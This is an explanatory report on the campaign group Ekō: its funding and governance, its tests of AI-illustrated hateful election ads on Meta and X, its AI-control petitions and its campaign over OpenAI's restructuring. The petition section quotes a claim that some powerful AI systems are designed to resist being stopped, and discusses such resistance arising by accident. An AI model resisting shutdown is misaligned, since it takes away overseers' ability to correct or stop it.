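# Ekō (formerly SumOfUs) and its campaigns on artificial intelligence companies

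## What is Ekō, and who directs and pays for it?

Ekō, called SumOfUs until 2023, is an international campaign group that works mostly online. It runs corporate-accountability campaigns, which try to change how large companies behave by putting public pressure on the companies, their directors, their investors or their regulators. Its targets have included Apple, Rio Tinto and Kellogg's. AI is a recent part of its work and, judging by the money given for it, a fairly small one. Ekō's role in AI policy comes from its tests of how platforms handle AI-generated election ads and its 2025 campaign against the restructuring of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI responded to that campaign with a subpoena, partly out of suspicion about who was funding Ekō.

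### From SumOfUs to Ekō

Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman, an Australian-American activist, founded SumOfUs in 2011. She had worked for the online campaign groups Avaaz and MoveOn and for the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions. Its first campaigns pressed Google to leave the US Chamber of Commerce, thanked Starbucks for supporting same-sex marriage, and called on Apple to make its suppliers treat their workers better. Stinebrickner-Kauffman left in 2016 and now heads a separate body, the Golden Gate Institute for AI. Hannah Lownsbrough succeeded her in November 2016, and Emma Ruby-Sachs took over as executive director in January 2020.

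Ekō said when it announced the new name that SumOfUs had grown from a small group campaigning mostly in the United States into a community of 20 million people working in seven languages, and that the old "math-pun name" no longer fitted. Staff were already using the new name in emails to members in February 2023. The District of Columbia, where the group is legally based, certified the change on 23 March, according to Ekō's audited *Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2024, issued in October 2025.

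A board of directors has legal control of Ekō, manages the executive director and is responsible for the group's finances, according to Ekō's *People and planet over profits*. Ruby-Sachs signed Ekō's latest Form 990, the annual return that American nonprofits file with the tax authority, on 13 November 2025. Siviq's *Sumofus*, a profile on a site that extracts data from such filings, reproduces much of the return, which covers 2024. Ekō had five voting directors, all independent, and Zeina Khalil Hajj was the chair. It reported 16 employees, and 23 at its offices abroad. The board sets the executive director's pay by comparing it with pay for similar posts. For 2024 Ruby-Sachs received $234,913, plus $66,477 in other compensation.

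### How a campaign runs

Staff come up with ideas for campaign targets, and members can send in their own. Ruby-Sachs says that hundreds of thousands of members also vote on the group's priorities. Staff then build a small version of the campaign before they commit much to it. In January 2014, *The Washington Post* described this approach as borrowed from technology start-ups, which release a "minimum viable product" (the simplest version that people can use) and spend more only if people respond.

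An online campaign group can usually test a campaign with an email that links to a petition. Staff can send two versions to different parts of the mailing list and compare how many people open, sign or give. This is called A/B testing, and Activist Handbook's *A/B testing* names SumOfUs among the groups that refined it on petition platforms. In Commons Library's *Ways to Predict Email Performance*, staff at GetUp, a similar group in Australia, describe running dozens of tests of subject lines and sometimes comparing whole campaigns. They would send a fundraising appeal to a small segment of the list and use the result to estimate whether it would raise enough to justify mailing everyone. Ekō's thresholds may differ from GetUp's, but by the same logic, a campaign that does badly with the first few thousand readers is not sent to the rest of the list.

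If the test goes well, staff send the email to the wider list, and the campaign moves from collecting signatures to delivering them. Members may also write to a chief executive or ask a question at a shareholder meeting. Their donations pay for the more expensive steps. Ekō says donors covered flights to London for Alaska Native leaders to attend the annual meeting of the mining company Rio Tinto, and supported shareholder resolutions at Apple. If an appeal raises more than the action costs, the surplus funds staff, technology and other core work, according to SumOfUs' *Frequently Asked Questions*, which predates the name change.

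In a typical campaign, SumOfUs petitioned the American cereal maker Kellogg's in February 2014 to be stricter with the palm-oil trader Wilmar or end their joint venture. Kellogg's then committed to buying only sustainably sourced palm oil, and Bloomberg reported on 14 February that it had acted "amid pressure".

It is reasonable to say that the petition contributed to Kellogg's commitment, since the company moved in the direction SumOfUs wanted soon after SumOfUs made a public demand. But other environmental groups were also pressing food companies over palm oil in the same period, so we cannot tell from the order of events what Kellogg's would have done without the petition. The commitment was also a promise about future purchases, so it does not show that the company broke with Wilmar or that any forest survived as a result.

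Critics say the group overstates its successes. InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center that profiles advocacy groups, gives two examples. SumOfUs claimed to have blocked the renewal of the European licence for glyphosate, a weedkiller, but the EU granted a new five-year licence in 2017. It also claimed to have helped stop the European Commission from approving Bayer's merger with Monsanto, which the Commission approved in 2018. InfluenceWatch is right about both outcomes. In the merger case, SumOfUs could fairly claim only that the Commission had opened an investigation and that the commissioner had replied to its members.

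Ekō's language has stayed triumphant since. Angus Wong's February 2023 email for Ekō, *Huge win*, opened with "We won!" about the defeat of the Pebble Mine in Alaska, then said in the next sentence that Ekō had "helped" the local tribes. The US Environmental Protection Agency made the decision. Ekō says 160,000 of its members sent the agency comments against the mine, but it is unclear how much they influenced the decision.

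### Who counts as a member

Ekō's members are the people it counts as part of its community, and they pay no dues. SumOfUs said in its FAQ that it emailed only people who had taken an action on its website, so signing one petition, perhaps years ago, appears to be enough to get on its email list.

The published totals do not agree. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Eko*, a directory entry last modified in March 2026, gives 22,823,008 people. Ekō says "over 23 million" in its audited accounts, but still says ten million on one copy of its funding page, although that copy has been updated to include income for 2024. The auditors' opinion covers the financial statements and does not guarantee the headcount.

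Figures for actions, donations and votes are a better guide than the membership total to how many people take part. Ekō says that tens of thousands of members act each day. It received about 314,000 online donations in 2023. The number of donors was lower, because monthly donors give twelve times a year. Even if each donation had come from a different person, donors would have been less than 2 per cent of the 20 million members Ekō claimed that year. If "hundreds of thousands" of voters meant as many as 900,000, they would be about 4 per cent of the 22.8 million in the directory.

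The votes are also not binding, and the board could set one aside. On its Form 990 for 2024, Ekō reported that neither members nor other people can elect directors and that board decisions don't need their approval, according to the data on Siviq. Members influence Ekō through what they sign, fund and vote for, and staff have good reason to follow them because most of the income comes from individuals.

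### Legal form and money

Ekō is a 501(c)(4) organisation, the US tax category for social welfare nonprofits. These groups pay no tax on their income, may lobby freely, and generally need not publish their donors' names. SumOfUs said in the FAQ that it chose this form over that of a charity, a 501(c)(3), because of its lobbying and work with trade unions. However, donors normally cannot deduct their gifts from their taxes.

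Since February 2024 Ekō has also had a linked charity, the Ekō Education Fund, a Delaware corporation with 501(c)(3) status. The fund exists for charitable, educational and scientific work, and the audited accounts include its figures. A Canadian affiliate, set up in 2016, dissolved in June 2024 and passed its remaining assets to Ekō.

SumOfUs took in $143,700 in its first year and about $4.9 million in 2015. Income passed $10 million in 2022 and has since fallen back. Ekō publishes this breakdown:

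| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | $10,166,378 | $8,775,984 | $9,060,174 |
| From individuals | 67.6% | 67.4% | 77.3% |
| From foundations | 30.0% | 27.1% | 22.2% |
| Other | 2.4% | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| Total spending | $11,050,514 | $10,312,881 | $9,336,728 |

Ekō states that it takes no money from corporations or governments, and it has long presented itself as reliant on small gifts. Mashable reported in November 2015 that about 85 per cent of its funds came from small donations by members, and in 2025 Ekō put the share at over 70 per cent. Neither figure is equivalent to the "individuals" row above, which can also include large gifts. In its tax filing for 2015, SumOfUs reported $595,000 from two anonymous donors, about 12 per cent of its income that year. Its filing for 2016 listed $631,515 from one anonymous person, about 14 per cent of income.

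A rough calculation for 2023 suggests that Ekō received little from individuals in large donations outside its online system. Multiplying its average online gift of $19.39 by the number of gifts yields about $6.1 million, slightly more than the $5.9 million it reported from all individuals, so the two figures do not quite reconcile. The online total could still include a few large gifts. Ekō has published no such figures for 2024, when its income from individuals rose by more than $1 million.

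Donors also restricted much of the money they gave in 2024, $6.3 million, to particular purposes. The largest was nature protection, at just under $3 million. Foundations gave only $2 million in total, so at least $4.3 million of the restricted money must have come from individuals. Appeals for a named cause would explain this. Ekō's *Our Campaigns* includes one to buy and protect a tract of the Amazon.

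At the end of the year, Ekō had yet to spend $2.3 million that donors had earmarked for particular purposes, but its total assets were $834,389, too little to pay for that work. The auditors, Galleros Robinson, found the accounts fairly presented but reported substantial doubt about whether Ekō could keep operating for another year. Ekō's management responded in the accounts that it had cut costs and restructured at the end of 2024, that its cash position had been positive since April 2025, and that it had kept to the restrictions on all major institutional grants.

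Several foundations have published their grants to Ekō. The largest known funder of its technology work is Luminate, a philanthropic organisation that the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Pam Omidyar set up. Luminate committed $2.7 million between 2022 and 2024. The first $950,000 was for People vs Big Tech, a European campaign network. The most recent grant, $800,000 over 40 months, was for "Big Tech Accountability". Kindora, which compiles grants from tax filings, also lists $150,000 each from Reset Tech and Reset Tech Action, which work on online threats to democracy.

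The largest funder on Kindora's list is the Tides Foundation, which gave $3.2 million in three grants. Tides passes on money for other donors, so it is often hard to tell where a grant originated. One case is traceable because the original donor, the Packard Foundation, published it. Packard's *Tides Foundation* grant list includes $150,000 in 2024 for Ekō's "Digital Mobilization team", paid through Tides from Packard's climate funding.

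Public records show the broad sources of Ekō's income and some of its institutional donors. They do not show who the large individual donors of 2015 and 2016 were, how many people give at that level now, or who originally provided most of the Tides money. A smaller gap is the source of Ekō's programme revenue, which the group reported as $400,000 in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, up from $250,000 the year before. The auditors define this revenue as payment for services under contract, but neither the return nor the auditors' report names the customer. These gaps are not evidence of improper funding, and the law allows most of them, but an outsider cannot rule out a particular donor from public documents alone.

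### When AI became part of the work

The earliest clear record of AI funding in Ekō's finances is from 2023. Ekō began that year with no money restricted to AI, received $500,000 for it during the year, and spent half in 2023 and half in 2024. The accounts do not name the donor, but it was probably Luminate. Luminate made a $500,000 grant to Ekō in 2023 and another of $450,000, and both amounts match new grants in Ekō's accounts for that year, where the $450,000 is for work on European data-protection rights.

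Staff may have worked on AI before the grant arrived, and Ekō had by then been campaigning against technology companies for over a decade. The amount of AI work is harder to measure because Ekō reports all its activities to the tax authority as a single programme. The restricted AI funding equalled about 4 per cent of campaign spending in each of the two years. That is a minimum, since Ekō also had a $300,000 grant in 2024 for work against disinformation, which can overlap with AI.

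Ekō came to AI through its earlier campaigns against big companies, and its concerns differ from those of groups founded to reduce catastrophic risk. The Center for AI Safety, for example, is best known for a one-sentence statement of May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Such groups worry chiefly about what very capable systems might do, or help someone do, even if the company that built them meant well. Ekō focuses on companies, asking who owns the technology, who profits from it, and whom it harms now. It also campaigns on harm to children, and in January 2024 it published a count of more than 33 million posts on TikTok and Instagram that it judged harmful to young users. Its ad tests came out of its work on elections.

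People who fear losing control of AI and people who distrust corporate power may both want a nonprofit board to keep its authority over OpenAI. They would be more likely to disagree about a company that was well governed, paid its taxes and treated its users decently while building a system that nobody knew how to control. Ekō's stated mission, to curb the power of corporations, applies much less to that case.

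## What did Ekō's tests of AI-generated election ads show, and what rules has it asked for?

Social media platforms review ads before running them and can take them down later. Researchers test the initial review by submitting an ad that clearly breaks the platform's rules, seeing whether the platform approves it, and withdrawing it before anyone sees it. Ekō has run two such tests with AI-generated images. The first was on Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in May 2024, during India's general election. The second was on Meta and X, just before Germany's election in February 2025. Most of the ads were approved in both tests.

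### The India test

India voted in seven phases in 2024. In each phase, the Election Commission bans election advertising during a "silence period" that runs from 48 hours before polling begins until voting ends. Ekō ran its test with India Civil Watch International, a human rights group based in North America, in phases three and four, which covered 189 constituencies.

The researchers opened new Facebook accounts outside India. They wrote ads in English, Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Kannada, based on slurs and false stories already circulating in Indian politics, and gave each ad a picture made with the image generators DALL-E, Midjourney or Stable Diffusion. They aimed the ads at districts about to enter the silence period, scheduled them to run during it, and withdrew them all before publication. Ekō's *As India election underway, Meta approves series of violent, inflammatory, Islamophobic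 AI-generated ads* describes the method and includes Meta's written reply.

Meta approved 14 of the 22 ads (64 per cent), each within 24 hours. It rejected five (23 per cent) for hate speech or incitement to violence. It rejected the other three (14 per cent) because they might count as ads about social issues, elections or politics, a ground that would also apply to a harmless political ad from a candidate who had not registered.

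Some of the approved ads called for Muslims to burn, and one called for the execution of an opposition politician. Two claimed that people were destroying voting machines and urged an uprising. According to Ekō's *Meta fails to stop violent and inflammatory AI-generated ads targeting Indian voters* (2024), one ad took the opposing political side, repeating a conspiracy theory popular among opponents of the ruling BJP about ending affirmative action for oppressed castes. Ekō says all 14 broke Meta's policies. That is hard to dispute for the calls to violence, but the caste ad is harder to judge because a reviewer would have had to know that the story was false.

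The accounts should have made Meta suspicious, because it requires anyone running political ads to confirm their identity and state who is paying. The researchers had not done this, and could not do it from dummy accounts abroad. Meta could therefore have rejected most or all of the 22 ads without deciding whether any of them was hateful. It rejected ads on that ground three times, which The Wire, an Indian news site, also highlighted from The Guardian's report on the test.

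Ekō also says that some rejected ads passed after small changes. Its report does not make clear whether the altered versions are among the 22. If they are, some of the ads were near-copies of others, which makes the percentages slightly less informative.

Meta did not dispute the counts. In its written reply, it asked Ekō for details of any content that might break Meta's rules and said it removes such content however it was made. It told Storyboard18, an Indian news site, that it has several layers of checks "both before and after an ad goes live". It also said it could not comment on the claims because the researchers had deleted the ads immediately.

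Ekō complains that Meta neither detected nor labelled any of the images as AI-generated. The disclosure rule Meta described in its reply is narrower than Ekō's report implies. Advertisers must disclose AI use in political and social-issue ads "in certain cases", namely when a realistic image, video or recording shows a real person doing something they did not do, or a realistic person or event that never existed. The rule would seem to cover a lifelike picture of a mosque on fire but not an obvious cartoon. It also relies on advertisers to disclose AI use themselves, which someone inciting a riot is unlikely to do. Meta had said it was building tools to label images from other companies' generators, but these had no visible effect at the approval stage. It is unknown whether a label would have appeared once an ad was running.

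Ekō also accused Meta of "potentially" breaching Indian election law by accepting ads for the silence period. Meta replied that political advertisers are responsible for obeying the law, and that it takes down potentially unlawful ads when the Election Commission flags them through a priority channel. Ekō's test could not assess that channel because nobody at the Commission saw the ads, but it did show that Meta had no working automatic block on such ads in districts about to vote.

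### The German test

In the week before Germany voted on 23 February 2025, Ekō submitted ten German-language ads to both Meta and X. The pictures, generated with DALL-E and Stable Diffusion, included a burning synagogue and immigrants crowded into a gas chamber. The texts called for the imprisonment or killing of migrants and for attacks on mosques and synagogues. Most of this is probably illegal in Germany, according to heise online's *Before the election*. Meta approved five of the ads within 12 hours, while X scheduled all ten instantly, as Swindle reported in *X, Meta Approved Antisemitic and Anti-Muslim Ads Targeting German Voters Before Election*. Ekō again cancelled every approved ad before it could appear. Inside Telecom's *Meta, X Approve Hate Speech on Platforms During German Elections* wrongly said that X displayed the ads.

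| Test | Ads submitted | Approved | Rejected for hate speech or incitement | Rejected as possibly political |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India 2024, Meta | 22 | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Germany 2025, Meta | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Germany 2025, X | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Meta approved five of the ten German ads and, going by the reasons it gave, rejected none of the others for their content. This may overstate the failure, because if Meta's software first checks whether an ad is political, the rejected ads may never have reached a check for hate speech. That would not explain why Meta approved the other five.

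Meta's response went further than it had in India. A spokeswoman, Lara Hesse, accepted that the ads broke Meta's policies and said that its systems had "detected and disabled the advertiser's page" before the company knew of the research. If so, a second layer did catch the advertiser. But the statement gives no time, and it matters a good deal whether Meta acted before or after the ads were due to start running. Swindle quotes no reply from X. X may do some of its checking between scheduling an ad and showing it, but its instant approval of all ten ads suggests that it did very little checking before approving them.

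Ekō's two tests are too small to establish a trend at Meta, though Ekō's spokesperson said after the German test that the company "appears to be backtracking across the board". Even if the 22 Indian ads had been a random sample of ads like them, Meta's true approval rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 43 to 80 per cent, and the range for its ten German ads is about 24 to 76. The drop from 64 per cent in India to 50 per cent in Germany therefore does not show that Meta improved. Meta rejected five ads for their content in India and none in Germany, but this does not show that it got worse. If it had been equally likely to reject an ad for its content in both countries, all five rejections would still have fallen in the larger Indian batch about one time in eight. The evidence on X is stronger because it approved all ten ads, and a platform that blocked even half of such ads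 would approve ten in a row about once in a thousand tries.

### Ads that voters did see

Ekō has also looked at ads that actually ran, using Meta's Ad Library, a public database that shows who paid for a political ad, roughly how much, and how often it appeared.

The larger study came out on 18 April 2024, the day before voting began in India. Ekō wrote it with India Civil Watch International and Foundation The London Story, a human rights group in the Netherlands led by members of the Indian diaspora. The London Story's *Slander, Lies, and Incitement* explains that the researchers downloaded the list of all advertisers in India for the 90 days to 25 March, went through the top 100 buyers and picked out 22 "shadow" advertisers, pages that promoted far-right messages without traceable funding. These had spent about $1 million, nearly 22 per cent of all spending in India on Meta ads about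 social issues, elections or politics. When the researchers tried to contact them, none of the phone lines worked and nobody answered the emails.

From 15 of these pages, the researchers chose 36 ads that they thought might break Indian election law. Some depicted Muslims as sexually violent invaders, and others called the opposition a "virus". Together, the 36 ads had between 65 and 66 million impressions. An impression is one appearance of an ad on a screen, so one person can account for many. Ekō's *New report* (2024), the press release for the study, refers to ads reaching "tens of millions of voters". That may be true, but an impression count can't establish it.

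The spending figures are more reliable because they come from Meta's own records, which others can check. *Shadow Network Of Pro-BJP Pages Spend Over ₹2 Cr On Meta Ads*, by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, covered the same main network, run around a page called Ulta Chashma, and put its spending since November at over 20 million rupees (roughly $240,000). The study also found that Meta had apparently failed to apply a rule on its help pages, which said that a page had to be more than 30 days old before it could use its own name as the disclaimer on election ads. Ulta Chashma ran over 650 such ads in its first 30 days.

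Ekō's smaller German study, published on 29 May 2024 ahead of the European elections, covered 23 ads. Regional branches or elected members of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, paid for most of them. The ads blamed Muslim immigrants for sexual violence and other crime, or argued for mass deportation. Several contained unlabelled images that appeared to be AI-generated, including one of an injured white woman. Ekō's *New report* (2024) gives the ads' total impressions as "over 470,000" in one place and "over half million" in another. Either total is under 1 per cent of the impressions for the 36 Indian ads.

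The real ads were, on the whole, much milder than the test ads. Reasonable people could disagree about whether Meta should have refused the AfD's ads, which were the paid messages of a legal party with seats in parliament, but few would disagree about refusing an ad that calls for gassing immigrants. The tests show that Meta and X approved extreme ads from unknown accounts, and the studies of real ads show that large sums were spent on hostile but mostly less extreme ones. Neither the tests nor the studies show that an ad as violent as the worst of Ekō's test ads ran in either election.

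The real ads also show why it matters whether Meta rejected a test ad for its content or because the account was unregistered. An established party can usually pass Meta's identity check, and the shadow pages in India had disclaimers on their ads. Only the content check could stop ads from advertisers like these.

### How far the tests reach

Test ads are good evidence only of what a platform approves before publication. A small number is enough for this because an ad that openly calls for murder should be rejected every time. Meta's 14 approvals in a week therefore show a gap in its review, whatever the exact approval rate.

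The tests cannot show how often real advertisers use the gap. Ekō wrote its ads to be unacceptable, and nobody outside the companies knows how many people submit similar ads. The tests also cannot show who would have seen the ads, because Ekō spent no money on delivering them and a platform may remove an ad after an hour or leave it up for a month.

Meta's complaint about deletion has some force, because withdrawing the ads made it impossible to see whether Meta's later checks would have caught them. But Ekō was right to withdraw them, since the alternative was to show incitement to real voters during an election. Ekō also cancelled the German ads before publication, and Meta still judged that they broke its rules. Ekō does not say in its India report whether it sent Meta the copies that Meta asked for.

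Evidence from outside Ekō's work shows that banned ads do get past Meta's whole system, including the later checks, in at least one category. Indicator's *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers* found thousands of new ads on Facebook and Instagram for apps that make fake nude pictures of real people, after Meta had announced new technology to identify such ads. Meta's staff may give hate speech during an election more attention than these ads, or less.

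The evidence is weakest on the role of AI. Ekō campaigner Maen Hammad said after the India test that Meta "can't even detect a handful of violent AI-generated images", but every ad in both tests had an AI image, and Ekō did not test the same texts with ordinary photographs or no picture for comparison. In many of the ads the words alone broke the rules, so software that read only the text should have stopped them. The tests mainly show a failure to catch hate speech, and the AI images may have made no difference.

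AI did make the ads easy to produce, and other sources give better evidence that political groups use it for that reason. *The use of generative AI by the German Far Right* (2025), by the extremism research group ISD, counted 883 posts with AI-generated content from German far-right accounts since April 2023. AfD accounts published more than 50 of them in October 2024 alone. In India, The Wire cites an Al Jazeera report on Hokage Modi Sama, an Instagram page that also features in the shadow-advertiser study. In 30 days the page paid to promote 363 pieces of political content, of which 50, about 14 per cent, were AI-generated. It marked them with hashtags such as #aiartwork, which Meta said was not an acceptable form of disclosure. These counts show that political groups do use AI-generated content and that making it is getting easier, but they don't show that the AI images persuaded or inflamed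 anyone more than a drawn cartoon would have.

Ekō blames these results on the platforms' "toxic business model", which depends on advertising and engagement. That may be true, but the approvals alone don't show whether a company let bad ads through for the money or because its software handles Kannada badly. Ekō could have tested the second explanation with its own data. Its India report repeats the long-standing criticism that Meta moderates other languages less well than English, but doesn't break down the 22 results by language.

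### What Ekō asked for

Most of Ekō's demands after these studies concern advertising and recommendation systems, and few concern AI. In India it endorsed a list of demands from more than 30 civil society groups, which asked Meta to refuse election ads during the silence period, vet advertisers' funding, ban shadow advertisers, let fact-checkers label ads, and end politicians' exemptions from hate speech rules. The groups also asked Meta to shut down recommendation systems based on personal data, which would affect all Facebook users year-round. In its reply to the May test, Meta did not offer a silence period of its own and pointed to its existing arrangements with the Election Commission.

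In Europe, Ekō could appeal to the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to democracy, public safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission enforces the Act. In May 2024, Ekō and other members of the People vs Big Tech network asked the responsible commissioner, Thierry Breton, to make platforms turn off recommendations based on profiling in the week before the European elections and the week of the vote. In February 2025, Ekō sent the Commission its German test results, as heise online and Ynetnews' *X and Meta approved antisemitic and anti-Muslim content in Germany* reported. The Commission was already investigating Meta and X under the Act.

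The European Commission is not known to have replied publicly to the German findings, and its later decisions dealt with other duties. In October 2025, its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) concerned researchers' access to data and, for Meta, the tools with which users report illegal content and contest moderation decisions. In December the Commission issued its first full decision under the Act, against X. That decision was about deceptive design, opaque advertising and barriers to researchers, according to *DSA enforcement decision against X and TikTok commitments good news for consumers* (2025) from BEUC, the European consumer organisation. Ekō cannot fairly claim either as a result of its test, but it may still benefit, since its studies of real ads depend on the kind of access that both cases were about.

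In January 2026, Ekō complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies, that EU institutions were improperly promoting X, Meta and YouTube on official websites, including in material for children. MLex reported the complaint in *X, Meta, YouTube targeted in Ombudsman complaint over EU website presence* (2026). No finding by the Ombudsman is publicly known.

Ekō had used shareholder votes before, and in December 2025 it backed a proposal asking Microsoft's board to report on how well the company stops customers from using its AI and cloud services to abuse human rights or break the laws of war. The lead filer was the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, an international organisation of Catholic women (Combs, *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal*, 2025), and GeekWire counted 58 co-filers. Institutional Shareholder Services,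 which advises investors on how to vote, supported the proposal, while its rival Glass Lewis opposed it.

The proposal failed, with 26.34 per cent in favour by Microsoft's official count. Ekō said the vote showed growing concern about Microsoft's contracts with the Israeli military. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, and its investment affiliate JLens welcomed the defeat. In a press release, ADL (2025) described the proposal as aligned with the movement to boycott Israel and as singling that country out. The request, which appears in PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*, refers to customers in general, but the filers cited Israel's alleged use of Microsoft products in their supporting argument. Microsoft had cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some of its cloud services in September, three months before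 the vote, so the result cannot have prompted that step.

### Petitions on powerful AI

In 2026 Ekō began to campaign on whether people can keep control of very capable AI systems, a question it had mostly left to others. It endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a coalition statement from March. Other endorsers include groups that work on catastrophic risk, such as the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI, along with trade unions and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Ekō and its linked charity handle sign-ups for the declaration.

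Ekō's sign-up page, *Pro Human Declaration*, lists five principles, including keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power and holding AI companies accountable. Ekō aims to collect a million signatures and deliver them to policymakers and company executives. The page keeps Ekō's usual focus on corporate power, and opens by saying that "tech billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" are seeking to keep AI unregulated. *The Human Statement*, Ekō's shorter version, demands only that powerful AI remain under "meaningful human control", which it defines as people being able to understand, guide and override AI systems, and the systems being accountable to those they affect.

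Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026) uses stronger language, saying that some of the most powerful systems now in development are "explicitly designed to resist being stopped". It names no such system and offers no evidence of any company's intent. A system could also resist shutdown unintentionally, because its training went wrong. That would need a different remedy, since a ban on deliberate design would not cover it.

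The petitions are also vaguer than Ekō's demands on election ads. They do not name a bill or specify which systems count as powerful and who should have authority to switch one off. That probably helped unions and religious conservatives to sign the same declaration, but it gives legislators little to vote on. The page for the Human Statement has shown 340,000 signatures, about a third of the target, but not how many came through Ekō. Even if all the signatories were Ekō members, they would be less than 2 per cent of the 23 million members Ekō claims.

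## What did Ekō do about OpenAI's restructuring, and what came of it?

In 2025 Ekō joined a campaign to keep OpenAI's business under the control of the nonprofit that founded it. OpenAI dropped the most disputed part of its restructuring plan that May, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware let a revised version go ahead in October. Many others had made the same demand, some earlier and with stronger legal arguments.

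### The plan and who could stop it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a commercial subsidiary, which it controlled, to raise money. Investors' profits were capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

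In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end this arrangement. The business would run itself and become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would hold a minority of the shares and do charitable work in health care, education and science.

OpenAI wanted to restructure mainly for financial reasons. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that being a nonprofit had made it hard for OpenAI to raise capital and to pay staff in shares. Fortune reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to receive all the money from a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. OpenAI also argued that the nonprofit would benefit, because a large shareholding in a successful company would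 pay for far more charity than it had ever done.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California both had a say in the restructuring. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. For OpenAI, that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, must ensure that charities operating in the state use their assets for charitable purposes.

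### The petition and the appeal to Ogunlesi

Ekō campaigned as a member of the People For AI Coalition, which asked both attorneys general to block the change. More than 110,000 people had backed the campaign as a whole by 12 May 2025, according to *Pressure Mounts on OpenAI Member, Ogunlesi, to Halt Firm’s Profit-driven Transition* (Sumaina, 2025), an article in the Nigerian newspaper THISDAY. Even if all of them came from Ekō's list, they would be about 0.5 per cent of the 23 million members Ekō claims.

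The coalition also cited a poll in which "a clear majority" of Californians wanted Bonta to block the plan. Neither Sumaina nor Leadership's *Nigerian Open AI Board Member Under Pressure As Global Campaign Gains Momentum* (2025) names the sponsor or gives the question or percentages. The poll is therefore weak evidence, since few voters knew much about OpenAI's legal structure and their answers would have depended heavily on how the pollster described it.

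Both newspapers were interested because the coalition had singled out Adebayo Ogunlesi, a Nigerian billionaire and investment banker who joined OpenAI's board in January 2025. The campaigners praised his appointment as a step forward for diversity and urged him to "rise to the moment". They also linked the issue to Nigeria by saying that generative AI had spread falsehoods during the country's 2023 presidential election.

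Emma Ruby-Sachs, Ekō's executive director, said that Ogunlesi had "the power to stop the transition", though he had only one vote on the board. According to OpenAI, he had also spent 23 years at the bank Credit Suisse, so he was not an obvious person to resist terms that investors wanted. He is not known to have replied. The appeal got coverage in Nigeria, but the articles by Leadership and Sumaina probably both draw heavily on a press release, because Leadership printed as its own reporting several sentences that Sumaina attributes to Ekō's Maen Hammad.

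Ekō's basic argument was that the plan would give control of a very powerful technology to investors interested only in profit, and would leave nobody with a legal duty to develop AGI safely and for everyone's benefit.

OpenAI had already changed its plan on 5 May, a week before Sumaina's article appeared, when it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control and choose the new corporation's directors. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, told staff the decision came "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, would not say how large a stake the nonprofit would get.

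Ruby-Sachs called the announcement "a welcome step in the right direction" but objected that OpenAI still planned to remove the profit cap, which she said would make more executives and investors "obscenely rich". She also wanted the people running OpenAI day to day to have an enforceable legal duty to put the mission first. The coalition kept asking Ogunlesi to block the transition. Its warning that the nonprofit would shrink to "a minority role" fitted the December plan better than the new one.

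### What the attorneys general obtained

On 28 October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object, in return for 20 commitments from OpenAI. The most detailed public assessment is Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and three legal and policy advocates who had campaigned against the plan. Their comparison comes down to this:

| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 deal |
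|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What does the nonprofit control? | Management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appointment of directors; approval of safety and security decisions |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No, apart from those powers |
| What is its financial stake? | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | $130 billion, or 26%, plus a warrant |

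The safety powers are the strongest part of the deal. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a model even when the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the corporation's board but can attend its meetings.

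Almost the same people sit on both boards, which weakens the nonprofit's power to appoint directors. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the nonprofit voted its 26 per cent against a removal, about 90 per cent of the other shares would have to be voted in favour. That percentage would fall if later share issues diluted the nonprofit's stake.

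Ekō objected to lifting the cap on shareholders' returns. The public does better under the new terms if OpenAI is moderately successful, and worse if it makes the enormous profits the cap was meant for. Suppose the caps had allowed investors and other shareholders a combined total of C dollars. Under the old terms the nonprofit would have received about 2 per cent of that, based on its reported stake in 2023, plus everything above it. Under the new terms it receives 26 per cent of all returns. Ignoring the warrant and dilution, the old terms pay the nonprofit more only if total returns exceed about 1.3 times C. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps, so outsiders cannot calculate this threshold in dollars.

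The warrant reduces the loss by an unknown amount. It entitles the nonprofit to more shares if the value of OpenAI's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years, but OpenAI has not said how many. Not For Private Gain worry that the warrant gives the nonprofit a financial reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better.

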